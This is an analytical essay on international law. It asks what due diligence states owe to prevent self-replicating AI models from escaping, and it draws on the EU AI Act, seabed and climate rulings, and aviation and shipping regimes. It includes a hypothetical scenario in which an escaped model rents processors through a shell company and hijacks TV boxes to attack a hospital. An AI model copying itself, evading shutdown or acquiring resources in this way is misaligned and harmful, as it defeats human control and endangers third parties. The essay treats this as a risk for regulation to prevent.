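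The regime is strongest on keeping rules up to date. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new statute, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year after a model's release, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss shows that the frameworks may be inadequate. The Code dates from 2025, but it repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" methods, so a developer can't keep using that year's replication tests. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time between reviews, given how quickly models have improved at replication.

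### Too weak or too heavy

Much of the criticism that the regime is too weak concerns enforcement. Benifei wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In a report cited by Lawfare, the policy group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The chapter's drafters, who call it the best framework of its kind in the world, agree that the office needs many more experts. They also warn that nobody there is assigned to track new developments at the frontier. This criticism is persuasive because it comes from people who want the regime to succeed.

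The best-known complaint from the other side came from Meta, which refused to sign because it thought the Code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The safety chapter does require time and money, including about four weeks for a typical evaluation and payment for outside testers. But a company can run several evaluations at once, and smaller companies may file shorter reports. For a developer that spends months training a model, this is a modest delay to learn whether the model can escape.

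TechInformed reports that xAI accused the Code of "overreach", but the company accepted the chapter on safety and rejected those on transparency and copyright. This weakens its objection as evidence against the safety rules. A government could copy those rules without the chapters xAI rejected.

The drafters raise a better objection about the burden. They estimate that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier. Applying the full process to them all would waste companies' money and the AI Office's time. But a higher threshold alone would miss more strong models trained with little computation. The drafters also suggest considering capabilities, which would help with both problems.

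### Whether other states should treat it as a floor or a model

No country outside the EU has to match the AI Act, but a court could use it as evidence of what a government can reasonably require. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code, which commits them to test for loss of control and protect their weights from insiders, so the United States would struggle to argue that American developers can't do these things. The Code's Safety and Security chapter also accepts precaution when scientific evidence is incomplete, which fits the ICJ's view that precaution is part of due diligence.

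The four duties in Article 55, backed by an authority that can investigate and punish, are therefore a sensible minimum for a state with a frontier developer. A government could instead choose licensing or constant inspection, which might work better. A government that required less than the EU does would need a good explanation, such as the absence of any model that could replicate.

The Act is less suitable as a complete model because the EU wrote it to protect its own market. Article 55 requires developers to consider risks "at Union level", and the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU. A country that copied this wording would tell its developers to look for harm within its own borders, whereas the duty of prevention concerns harm to other states. Its law would also carry over the uncertainty about models that never go on sale.

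The Code's safety chapter is easier to reuse than the Act's rules on scope. A government could adopt most of the chapter's steps but apply them to anyone who trains or runs a frontier model on its territory, and include harm in other countries. It should also set a minimum replication test, require it before any agent gets internet access, and empower officials to stop a model that nobody has put on the market. Cloud providers would still need separate rules.

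## How much a state with little AI industry must do

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so a law like Article 55 of the EU AI Act would have nobody to regulate there. An escaped model could still rent computers in those countries' data centres or hijack household devices. International courts have differed on whether a state with little money or expertise may do less than a rich one. In 2011, judges held every state that sponsors seabed mining to the same general duties. In climate change rulings in 2024 and 2025, judges let the required effort vary with a state's means.

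### Equal duties for seabed mining

Nauru, which prompted the seabed opinion, had a good case for special treatment. Poisel's *Deep Seabed Mining* gives its population as about 10,000 and its output as $5,462 a head, or roughly $55 million in total. The company it sponsored wanted to explore 74,830 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, more than 3,500 times the country's own area. Nauru contrasted its possible liability with that from mining on land, where a state generally risks only what it already has.

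In paragraphs 151 to 163 of the ITLOS opinion, the judges held that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to developed and developing states that sponsor seabed mining. They relied partly on the wording of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which promotes developing states' participation only "as specifically provided for" in its part on the seabed. That part reserves mining areas for developing states and offers their staff training, but doesn't reduce their responsibilities as sponsors.

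The judges also reasoned that if poorer sponsors owed less, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get "less burdensome regulations and controls". They said the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would undermine uniform protection of the seabed.

The judges allowed one exception. The mining regulations take their precautionary approach from the Rio Declaration, which asks states to apply it "according to their capabilities", so a developed state may have to take more precautions. The duty to follow best environmental practices has no such qualification. Even where capability counts, the judges considered a state's scientific knowledge and technical skill in the relevant field rather than whether it is classed as "developing". For AI, a middle-income country with strong computer science departments might therefore have to do more than a richer country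 without them.

French (2011) points out in *From the Depths* that the judges did not include a state's level of development among the several factors they listed as changing what due diligence requires. Yet they made precaution part of due diligence and let precaution vary with capability, which French calls a paradox. He prefers the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles, where a state's economic level is a factor but "cannot be used to dispense the State from its obligation".

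### Duties that grow with a state's means

The idea that stronger states owe more dates back at least to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British shipyards had built for the Confederacy. The UN Watercourses Convention's *All appropriate measures* quotes the formula that the United States used against Britain in that case, under which a state's care should match "the dignity and strength of the power which is exercising it".

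In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice judged a state's duty to prevent genocide more by its influence than by its wealth. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after taking Srebrenica in July 1995, and the court had to decide whether the government in Belgrade had done enough to prevent it. The court began with a state's "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit the crime (para. 430), which depends on distance, on political and other links, and on what international law permits the state to do. Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did because it had given them money and military support, and it breached its duty by doing nothing.

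Under this judgment, a state can't excuse inaction by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a country could not justify leaving a copy running by showing that other copies were running elsewhere. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, however, Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because the court could not conclude that action by Serbia would have averted it.

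The judgment is only a partial guide for AI. The judges said they were interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. They also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, whereas the climate opinion applies the duty of prevention to a risk before any harm occurs.

The climate rulings deal more directly with a state's means. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2024) called the standard of care for greenhouse gas emissions stringent, but in paragraph 241 it accepted that a state with "greater capabilities and sufficient resources" must do more than a state with less. The weaker state must still do whatever it can. This time the treaty's wording supported a standard that varies between states, since under the article on marine pollution states are to act "in accordance with their capabilities".

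A year later the ICJ reached much the same result under customary law in its climate opinion. It treated a state's capability as a key factor in setting the standard (paragraphs 290 to 292), and it expects more of a state as its economy and capacity grow. The court declined to sort countries simply into developed and developing ones, because each country's circumstances matter. Limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

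Paragraph 283 of the same opinion seems more lenient. If a state lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it properly, its failure to take preventive measures may not amount to a lack of diligence. The two passages are consistent if paragraph 283 excuses particular failures and paragraph 292 rules out a blanket excuse. A country without AI specialists might be excused for not recognising a replicating model from a strange pattern of processor use. It could hardly use that excuse once a foreign government had sent it the machine's address, because ordering a company to switch off a server takes no scientific research.

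In its commentary, the International Law Commission also expects every government, however poor, to show at least some vigilance and do some monitoring of hazardous activities on its territory. The Commission wasn't writing about AI, but for replication this would plausibly mean knowing which data centres are in the country, answering foreign warnings and having the legal power to get a machine switched off.

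### Why the courts differed

The difference comes partly from the treaties, since the seabed rules did not allow a generally lower standard for less capable states and the article on marine pollution did. But the ICJ was applying customary law when it made capability a key factor, so the treaties cannot fully explain the difference.

Nauru could have declined to sponsor a mine, and it stood to gain if the venture succeeded. No country can opt out of climate change in that way, because every country has emissions from vehicles, farms and power stations. The ICJ observed that the danger comes from the sum of these activities, to which states have contributed very unequally. Holding low and high emitters to the same standard would be hard to defend. Requiring a government that wants mining revenue to supervise the mine is much less harsh.

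Replication involves both kinds of risk. A frontier laboratory or a large data centre is like a mine, because an identifiable company runs it and the government could have refused to allow it. Insecure household devices are more like emissions, because every country has them without any government having decided to, and each device adds a little to the danger.

The rulings can therefore be reconciled if a state owes the full standard of care for a risky activity it invites, but only what its means allow for a risk it is merely exposed to. No court has adopted this rule, and the climate opinion fits it imperfectly, because governments also choose to license oil refineries and the ICJ did not exclude refineries from what it said about capability. But the judges thought it important that all states assess particularly significant individual projects before they begin, which brings large projects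 closer to the equal standard.

The rule also needs to define "invites". Granting a permit or a tax break for a data centre clearly counts. A start-up that trains a model without officials knowing is harder to classify. But if the government learns of the start-up and lets it continue, that is much the same as issuing a permit. The same should apply if the government would have known had it asked, because otherwise officials would have a reason not to ask.

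The full standard applies to the activity, so countries don't all need equally large authorities. A country with one data centre needs fewer inspectors than a country with 50, but it should scrutinise that data centre just as closely.

### Three countries and one escaped model

Suppose the first of three countries has three frontier developers. The second has two million people and two foreign-owned data centres, which rent out 40,000 AI processors between them. The third has five million people, no data centre of this kind and a police cyber unit of four officers. If the duty of prevention covers AI, they would owe roughly the following:

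| Measure | Country with developers | Country with foreign data centres | Country with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Law covering developers and cloud providers | Law covering data centres and anyone who trains models in them | Short law that lets officials have a machine disconnected |
| Approval and prior assessment | Licence for frontier training, or an equal power to forbid dangerous steps | Power to refuse frontier training that nobody can supervise | None until somebody plans frontier training there |
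| Containment and shutdown | Secure weights, closed training networks and tested halts | Power to suspend rented machines at any hour | Help from internet companies in cutting off infected devices |
| Customer checks | Required of all providers of AI processors | Required of all providers of AI processors; the main preventive measure | None until a provider opens |
| Incident reporting | Developers report escapes; officials warn other countries | Data centres report suspicious accounts; officials pass reports abroad | A contact point that answers foreign warnings |
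| Inspection and penalties | Expert authority with large fines | Small inspectorate paid for by the data centres | Ordinary police and telecoms regulator |
| Household devices | Strict security rules for manufacturers | Basic rules for imported devices | Basic rules for imported devices, phased in |

A model escapes from a developer in the first country. It rents 200 processors in the second country under the name of a new company. It uses them to hijack TV boxes in the third country, and the boxes flood a hospital's network with traffic.

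The first country would have to explain whether it had required a replication test, a closed training network and a working halt mechanism. It would face the strictest standard because it had the most experts and the most influence over the developer. It would still have a duty after the model had left the country, because it could send the other two governments the model's fingerprint and the developer's contact details.

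In the second country, a court would ask whether the provider had checked who owned the new company and whether an official could have suspended the 200 processors that night. Poverty would be a weak defence, because the data centres earn enough to pay for their own supervision. If they charge $2 an hour for each processor and rent out 70% of them on average, their annual revenue is:

40,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ $490 million

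A fee of 0.5% would raise about $2.45 million, enough for 24 inspectors at $100,000 each. A government that took the tax revenue but charged no such fee would struggle to show that it had used all the means at its disposal.

The second country's duties would grow if a foreign company used those data centres to train a frontier model, because the training would take place on its territory even if every engineer worked abroad. A government that could not supervise the training should not allow it without help from an authority that could.

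The third country is mainly a victim, but it still has duties to others because its hijacked TV boxes could attack hospitals elsewhere. Four officers can't clean the infected boxes in thousands of homes in a day, but they can ask the largest internet companies to disconnect them, and then ask the smaller companies. Taking a week to reach the last network might be reasonable, but leaving the first country's warning unopened for a week would not be.

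### The danger of lightly regulated hosts

An industry can concentrate in states with which it has little other connection, as shipping has. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, though foreigners own most of those ships. In 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled roughly 100,000 tonnes of oil.

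A popular ship register can still be strict, however. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on European port authorities' list of better-performing flags for years. Ships under a flag with a bad record face more inspections in port, which gives owners a reason to avoid it. A data centre stays in one country, so other governments have fewer chances to check it and would have to rely on controlling its supply of chips or its access to their markets.

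French doubts that ships and seabed sponsors are directly comparable, though he accepts that different standards would undermine uniform regulation. The seabed record is mixed. When Nauru and Tonga applied in 2008, both companies they sponsored were subsidiaries of Nautilus Minerals, whose shares traded in Toronto and London. This corporate structure worried the judges, but it doesn't prove that Nautilus wanted weaker rules. Nauru's company had applied for one of the reserved areas, so Nautilus had another good reason to work through a developing state.

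Large states were not obviously more careful than small ones. Poisel infers from the opinion, without checking, that only Germany and the Czech Republic had passed relevant laws, although 12 contractors held exploration contracts and their sponsors included China, Russia and South Korea. If the inference is correct, many capable governments had not passed such laws, so a low standard for small states was only part of the problem.

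Computing could move to lenient countries faster than ships or mines could. A data centre takes a year or more to build, but a customer can transfer a program to another country in minutes. A host country with weak rules may therefore attract risky customers well before it attracts new data centres. An escaped model could apply to many providers at once, so a host country would be unwise to save money on customer checks.

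### Asking for help and receiving it

Under the 2001 articles, a state that lacks expertise should seek help from international organisations where necessary. Free help also counts among the means at a state's disposal. If Britain's AI Security Institute offered to train ten officials from the country with the data centres and its government did not reply, that government could not convincingly argue later that it had no trained officials.

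It is less clear that a state can demand help. The Seabed Disputes Chamber said that developing states should receive necessary assistance, including training. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea was more specific in 2024, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to help developing countries prevent marine pollution. This help includes training staff, supplying equipment, advising on monitoring and preparing environmental assessments, and the judges thought it could include money. International organisations must also give developing countries preference when allocating funds and technical assistance for this purpose. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide climate finance.

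All these claims rest on treaties, and no equivalent treaty covers AI. The nearest substitute is the customary duty to cooperate, but the ICJ has recognised that duty for the environment and lets states choose how they cooperate. A country with data centres could reasonably ask a leading AI power for training and criticise a refusal, but it would probably not persuade a court to order that power to pay.

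Leading AI powers have a selfish reason to help states with little AI industry, because a model that escaped from one of their own companies might survive in a state with weak controls. Modest help can achieve a good deal. Tonga passed a seabed minerals law in 2014 and Nauru passed one in 2015, both with advice from an EU-funded regional programme. These laws show that small states can legislate for a highly technical industry, though not that they can enforce what they pass.

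Poisel also proposes making the sponsored company pay for experienced consultants and lawyers from developed states. This would work for data centres too, as long as the government chose the experts. Otherwise they would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors that factories in Gujarat used to hire.

### Whether equal standards are fair, and whether unequal ones are safe

A state that hosts data centres for foreign AI companies could fairly object to being held to the same standard as the states that lead in AI. The foreign companies build the models and keep most of the profit, while the host earns some tax and must supervise technology it did not invent. The leading states also built their AI industries under very few rules. Nauru made a similar complaint in 2010, when it warned that large liabilities might keep developing states out of seabed mining.

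That did not happen. In July 2011, five months after the opinion, the International Seabed Authority approved four exploration contracts, including those of the companies that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. Poisel suggests that Nauru may have exaggerated its fears, or may have judged that early exploration would do little damage. Nauru also risked less liability than it had feared, because a sponsor doesn't have to cover compensation that the company can't pay. The judges suggested a trust fund to cover damage left uncompensated. AI developers and cloud providers could finance a similar fund.

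The objection is still right that somebody has to bear the cost and that a poor country can't always afford to turn an investor away. But that is a reason to charge the companies and help the host state, since a lower standard would shift part of the cost to whoever the next escaped model harms.

People who worry most about safety might object to any variation in the standard between countries. An escaped model needs only one weak country, and an attack does a hospital the same damage whether it comes from a rich country or a poor one. Governments could also exaggerate their poverty. These objections are strong when applied to data centres, which should meet the full standard because the government agreed to have them and can make their operators pay.

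It is weaker for household devices. Requiring the country with four cyber officers to match Germany's protection would not give it more officers. It would more likely produce a law that nobody enforces, which would put the country in breach under Pulp Mills without protecting anybody. The hospital would be safer if those officers had a short list of duties they could perform, such as answering a warning within an hour and getting the worst-infected networks disconnected. The list should lengthen as the country grows richer, and immediately if the government invites a data centre.

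## Adopting foreign or international standards by reference

A government with four cyber officers can't write its own technical rules for frontier models, but it could adopt another body's standard by reference, which means passing a domestic law that names the standard and gives it legal force. The safety chapter of the EU Code is dozens of pages long, but a law adopting it could fit on one page. Countries have regulated ships and aircraft this way for decades, and international auditors have checked the results.

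### Fixed references, moving references and recognition

A law can name one dated version of a standard, which is a fixed reference, or whatever version is current, which is a moving reference. It can also recognise another state's approval. In that case officials don't apply the foreign rules themselves, but accept a foreign regulator's decision about a particular model. A clause of each kind might read as follows:

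- Fixed reference: "Anyone who trains a frontier model in this country must follow the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in the version of 10 July 2025."
- Moving reference: "Anyone who trains a frontier model in this country must follow the current Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and any amendment takes effect here after 90 days unless the minister rejects it."
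- Recognition: "The authority may treat a frontier model as approved in this country while an approval from a foreign regulator listed in the schedule remains in force."

The choice between fixed and moving references matters when the original changes. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI, days before they were due to apply. A country with a moving reference to the AI Act would have postponed its own rules too, while one with a fixed reference would have kept the original date. But a fixed reference can preserve a mistake. If a country had copied California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and California then lowered it to 10²⁵, that country would still exempt models that California had begun to regulate.

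There are few foreign approvals for a state to recognise yet. The EU can object to a frontier model but doesn't approve it, and China's review before public release concentrates on content. If a leading AI power introduced licensing, a small state could accept its licences. This would save the small state the cost of its own testers, but it would then depend on how carefully the foreign authority had done its work.

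### "No less effective" than the international rules

The law of the sea lets states choose how they legislate but limits how weak their rules can be. In its 2011 opinion, ITLOS explained that the International Seabed Authority's environmental rules are a "minimum standard of stringency" for a state that sponsors mining (paragraph 240). It found the same approach in Article 209 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (paragraph 241). Under that article, a state's rules on pollution from seabed mining by ships and installations under its flag must be "no less effective than the international rules, regulations, and procedures".

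This wording suits adoption by reference because it compares what the rules achieve, so a state can copy the international text, refer to it or write its own. The minimum also rises when the Authority tightens its rules, so a state whose law refers to a fixed version of them could fall below the minimum without changing that law. The judges said that states must keep their national measures under review so that they meet "current standards".

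The seabed regime also uses recognition. Each member state must make decisions of the Seabed Disputes Chamber enforceable in the same way as judgments of its own highest court, and the judges noted that some countries may need specific legislation to do so. A small state could give similar force to a foreign order to suspend servers running an escaped model, and have a local judge review the order the next day.

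No international body regulates AI the way the International Seabed Authority regulates deep-sea mining, so no international minimum standard binds every state. A country that adopts the EU Code chooses a standard it has no legal duty to match.

### How small states regulate ships and aircraft

Nearly every country belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes standards for aircraft, crews and airports under the 1944 Chicago Convention. A member that can't comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. The convention also requires members to accept each other's certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, so an airliner doesn't need a new certificate for every country it visits.

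Small states often borrow detailed rules from a neighbour. Several Pacific island countries, including Samoa and Tonga, have based their aviation rules on New Zealand's. They also share inspectors through the Pacific Aviation Safety Office, whose members include Nauru. In the Eastern Caribbean, six independent island states have gone further and set up a single civil aviation authority.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes most of the technical rules for shipping. The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state's pollution laws to have at least the same effect as generally accepted international standards. Flag states often delegate ship surveys to classification societies, which are private bodies that inspect and certify ships. The IMO's main safety convention still requires the government to "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency of the inspection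 and survey".

That guarantee failed with the tanker *Erika*. The ship flew Malta's flag and had valid certificates from an Italian classification society when it broke apart off Brittany in December 1999, spilling about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later held the society partly responsible. A country that accepted a foreign laboratory's assurance that a model could not replicate would run a similar risk.

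Under regional agreements in Europe, Asia, the Caribbean and elsewhere, port inspectors can also check visiting ships and detain dangerous ones, whatever their flag. Foreign inspectors have no comparable chance to examine a model in another country's data centre.

### What the audits found

ICAO has run compulsory audits of its members' safety oversight since 1999. The audits cover eight elements, and countries have generally scored better on legislation than on employing qualified inspectors, monitoring airlines and correcting the problems that inspectors find.

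Thailand had been an ICAO member for decades and had international standards to follow, but it had too little capacity to apply them. In 2015, auditors raised a significant safety concern about how it certified airlines, and Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand had to re-examine its airlines before ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

The IMO's audits, compulsory since 2016, have found similar weaknesses. Some governments had joined conventions without passing all the laws needed to apply them, and others had delegated ship surveys to classification societies without properly supervising those societies.

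These audits are also the best argument for the system, because they let other countries learn of Thailand's problem and act on it. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Nobody audits how well governments supervise AI, so a state that adopted the EU Code and then ignored it might go unnoticed until a model did damage abroad.

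### Standards a state could adopt now

The EU Code is the only text on this list that gives developers specific duties on replication. A country outside the EU could adopt most of the Code's safety chapter under a domestic law with a wider scope than the AI Act's. It should also plan for the Code to be replaced, since Article 55 of the AI Act lets developers rely on the Code only until a European standard for these models exists.

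The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes, and auditors can certify companies that follow it. It contains no replication test, so a developer could be certified without checking whether its model can copy itself. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have focused on high-risk uses such as recruitment, which have little to do with replication.

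A European standard for household devices, ETSI EN 303 645, would do more against small replicating models, although it wasn't written for AI. It bars manufacturers from giving every device the same default password and calls for security updates. Singapore and Finland already recognise each other's security labels for such products. A small country without a testing laboratory could require imported TV boxes and routers to carry either country's label.

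### The proposals of autumn 2026

Politicians have promised much more than they have drafted. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers issued a joint statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

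The statement mentions AI systems that gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but it doesn't mention replication or specify a test that a law could adopt. Its signatories include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which host large data centres, but not the United States or China. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called the leaders' interest in an international institution an excellent first step and argued for independent and binding oversight.

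Guterres made his own proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants a framework with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation, and support for countries that need help applying it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to that deadline.

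Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Human control would include being able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, which is much of the purpose of containment and shutdown rules. The announcement warns of AI that improves itself but doesn't mention AI that copies itself.

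The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Since the institute wrote RepliBench, it could easily include a replication test, and small states would have good reason to ask for one. They can't adopt a British AI law in the meantime, because Britain is putting international agreement first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A separate British cybersecurity bill would regulate data centres and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Once Parliament passes it, other states that host data centres could copy those rules.

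| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage of replication | What a state could adopt now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | In use | Named as a risk, with duties to test and report | Most of its steps |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | No specific test | Management and record-keeping duties |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Written for rules that the EU has postponed | None specific to frontier models | Little that would prevent replication |
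| ETSI EN 303 645 | In use | Indirect, through safer household devices | The whole standard |
| Leaders' call of September | Published statement | Not named; mentions unauthorised access | Principles only |
| UN framework | Proposed | No text yet | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Not named; calls for human control | Nothing until the standards appear |

Scientists have been more direct than governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures have supported, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss. A parliament could still write the Beijing proposal into law, but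 it would need to add a test, because "able to copy itself" could mean anything from copying a file on an open server to surviving for months on defended servers.

### Why adoption strengthens a state's case

Adopting a standard can help a state show due diligence even if no treaty required it. The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 287 of *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) that states must take current standards into account and that these "may arise from binding and non-binding norms". Such norms include decisions by treaty conferences and "recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate".

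If the same approach applies to AI, the EU Code can help show what a careful government would do, even though developers sign it voluntarily. A small state that adopted it could show that it had looked at current practice and chosen a recognised standard, which would be a good answer to the charge that its rules were arbitrary. It would also go further than the Code by making the steps compulsory.

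Under the same paragraph, a court could use the Code as evidence against a state even if that state had adopted nothing. A government that signed the September call would find it especially hard to argue that testing before release is an unreasonable demand.

The weight a standard deserves depends on who accepts it. The Code has strong support among American developers, most of whom have signed at least its safety chapter, but much less in China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China to secure global guardrails. A standard that both countries accepted would be much better evidence of what international law requires than one used only in Europe.

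In its climate opinion, the court said that a state outside the climate treaties may fulfil its customary duties by cooperating in an equivalent way, but that it must show that its policies and practices conform. Similarly, a country that borrows the EU's rules could point to the text it had adopted, but would also need inspection records to show that companies were following it.

### Who makes the law

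Moving references raise a constitutional problem because they let a foreign body change domestic law without a vote. US federal agencies may incorporate only the approved edition of a document, so later revisions don't apply. Australian regulations generally may not incorporate an outside document as it changes over time unless an Act permits it. Canada has allowed moving references more widely in federal regulations since 2015, provided the document is accessible.

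A fixed reference avoids most of these difficulties but may age too quickly. In the tests by Air and colleagues, models became far better at replication within a year, and a parliament that took that long to update its reference would have missed the whole change. The parliament could instead let a minister adopt new versions by order, while keeping the right to cancel the order. The model clause above, with its 90-day delay, would serve the same purpose where the constitution allows it.

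People must also be able to read the law that binds them. The EU Code is free, but ISO sells its standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission could not withhold four product-safety standards from the public, because they formed part of EU law. A government that adopts an ISO standard should therefore buy the right to publish it, or at least provide free copies to companies and courts.

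### Standards written by other countries

Small states had no vote on the EU Code. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at the November summit that such countries rarely get a say in the rules they have to live with, as allAfrica reports. Guterres noted at the same summit that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. ICAO's standards are easier to defend on this ground because the countries that apply them are members.

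This argument works better against moving references than against adoption itself. A parliament that reads the 2025 Code and votes for it has made a choice, just as it would by copying a neighbour's criminal law. It has much less control over what the EU might add in 2028. The best remedy would be taking part in the drafting, which the UN framework and the Manchester Compact could still allow. Small states would have more influence there if they negotiated as a group, and more again if they applied the same standard afterwards, because a developer can do without one island's customers but probably not those of 40 countries.

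Borrowed rules may also not suit the country that adopts them. In a country that only hosts data centres, the Code might not bind any company. That country needs customer checks, for which no international AI standard exists, so it would have to extend its own anti-money-laundering rules.

Mottley also wants her government to buy foreign models only if it can cut off access to them in an emergency. The Code doesn't provide a way to do this. Cutting off access would help if a hosted model misbehaved, but it wouldn't affect a copy that had left its developer's servers.

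### Adoption without enforcement

The most serious objection to adoption is that a state can easily end up with excellent rules and nobody to apply them, and the audits of airlines and shipping support this objection. A one-page law that names the EU Code can quickly give a state binding rules, but the government still has to find people who can read a developer's risk report and order a halt. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, made a similar point about technology in The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), warning that access to advancing technology will mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it.

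Sharing the work is more realistic than expecting each small state to hire a full staff. If it takes five people to staff one desk at all hours, six states with separate desks would need 30 people. At $100,000 per person, that would cost $3 million a year. A shared desk would cost $500,000, or about $83,000 per state. Each parliament would have to authorise the desk to suspend machines in its country, or the state would have to keep an official on call to sign the order.

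Countries could share testing too. Britain is offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, and participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of processors, which could run replication tests when idle. Guterres argued in July that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. But the oil tanker *Erika* had its certificates in order when it sank, so a government that relies on a foreign test should see the full results and keep the power to refuse the model.
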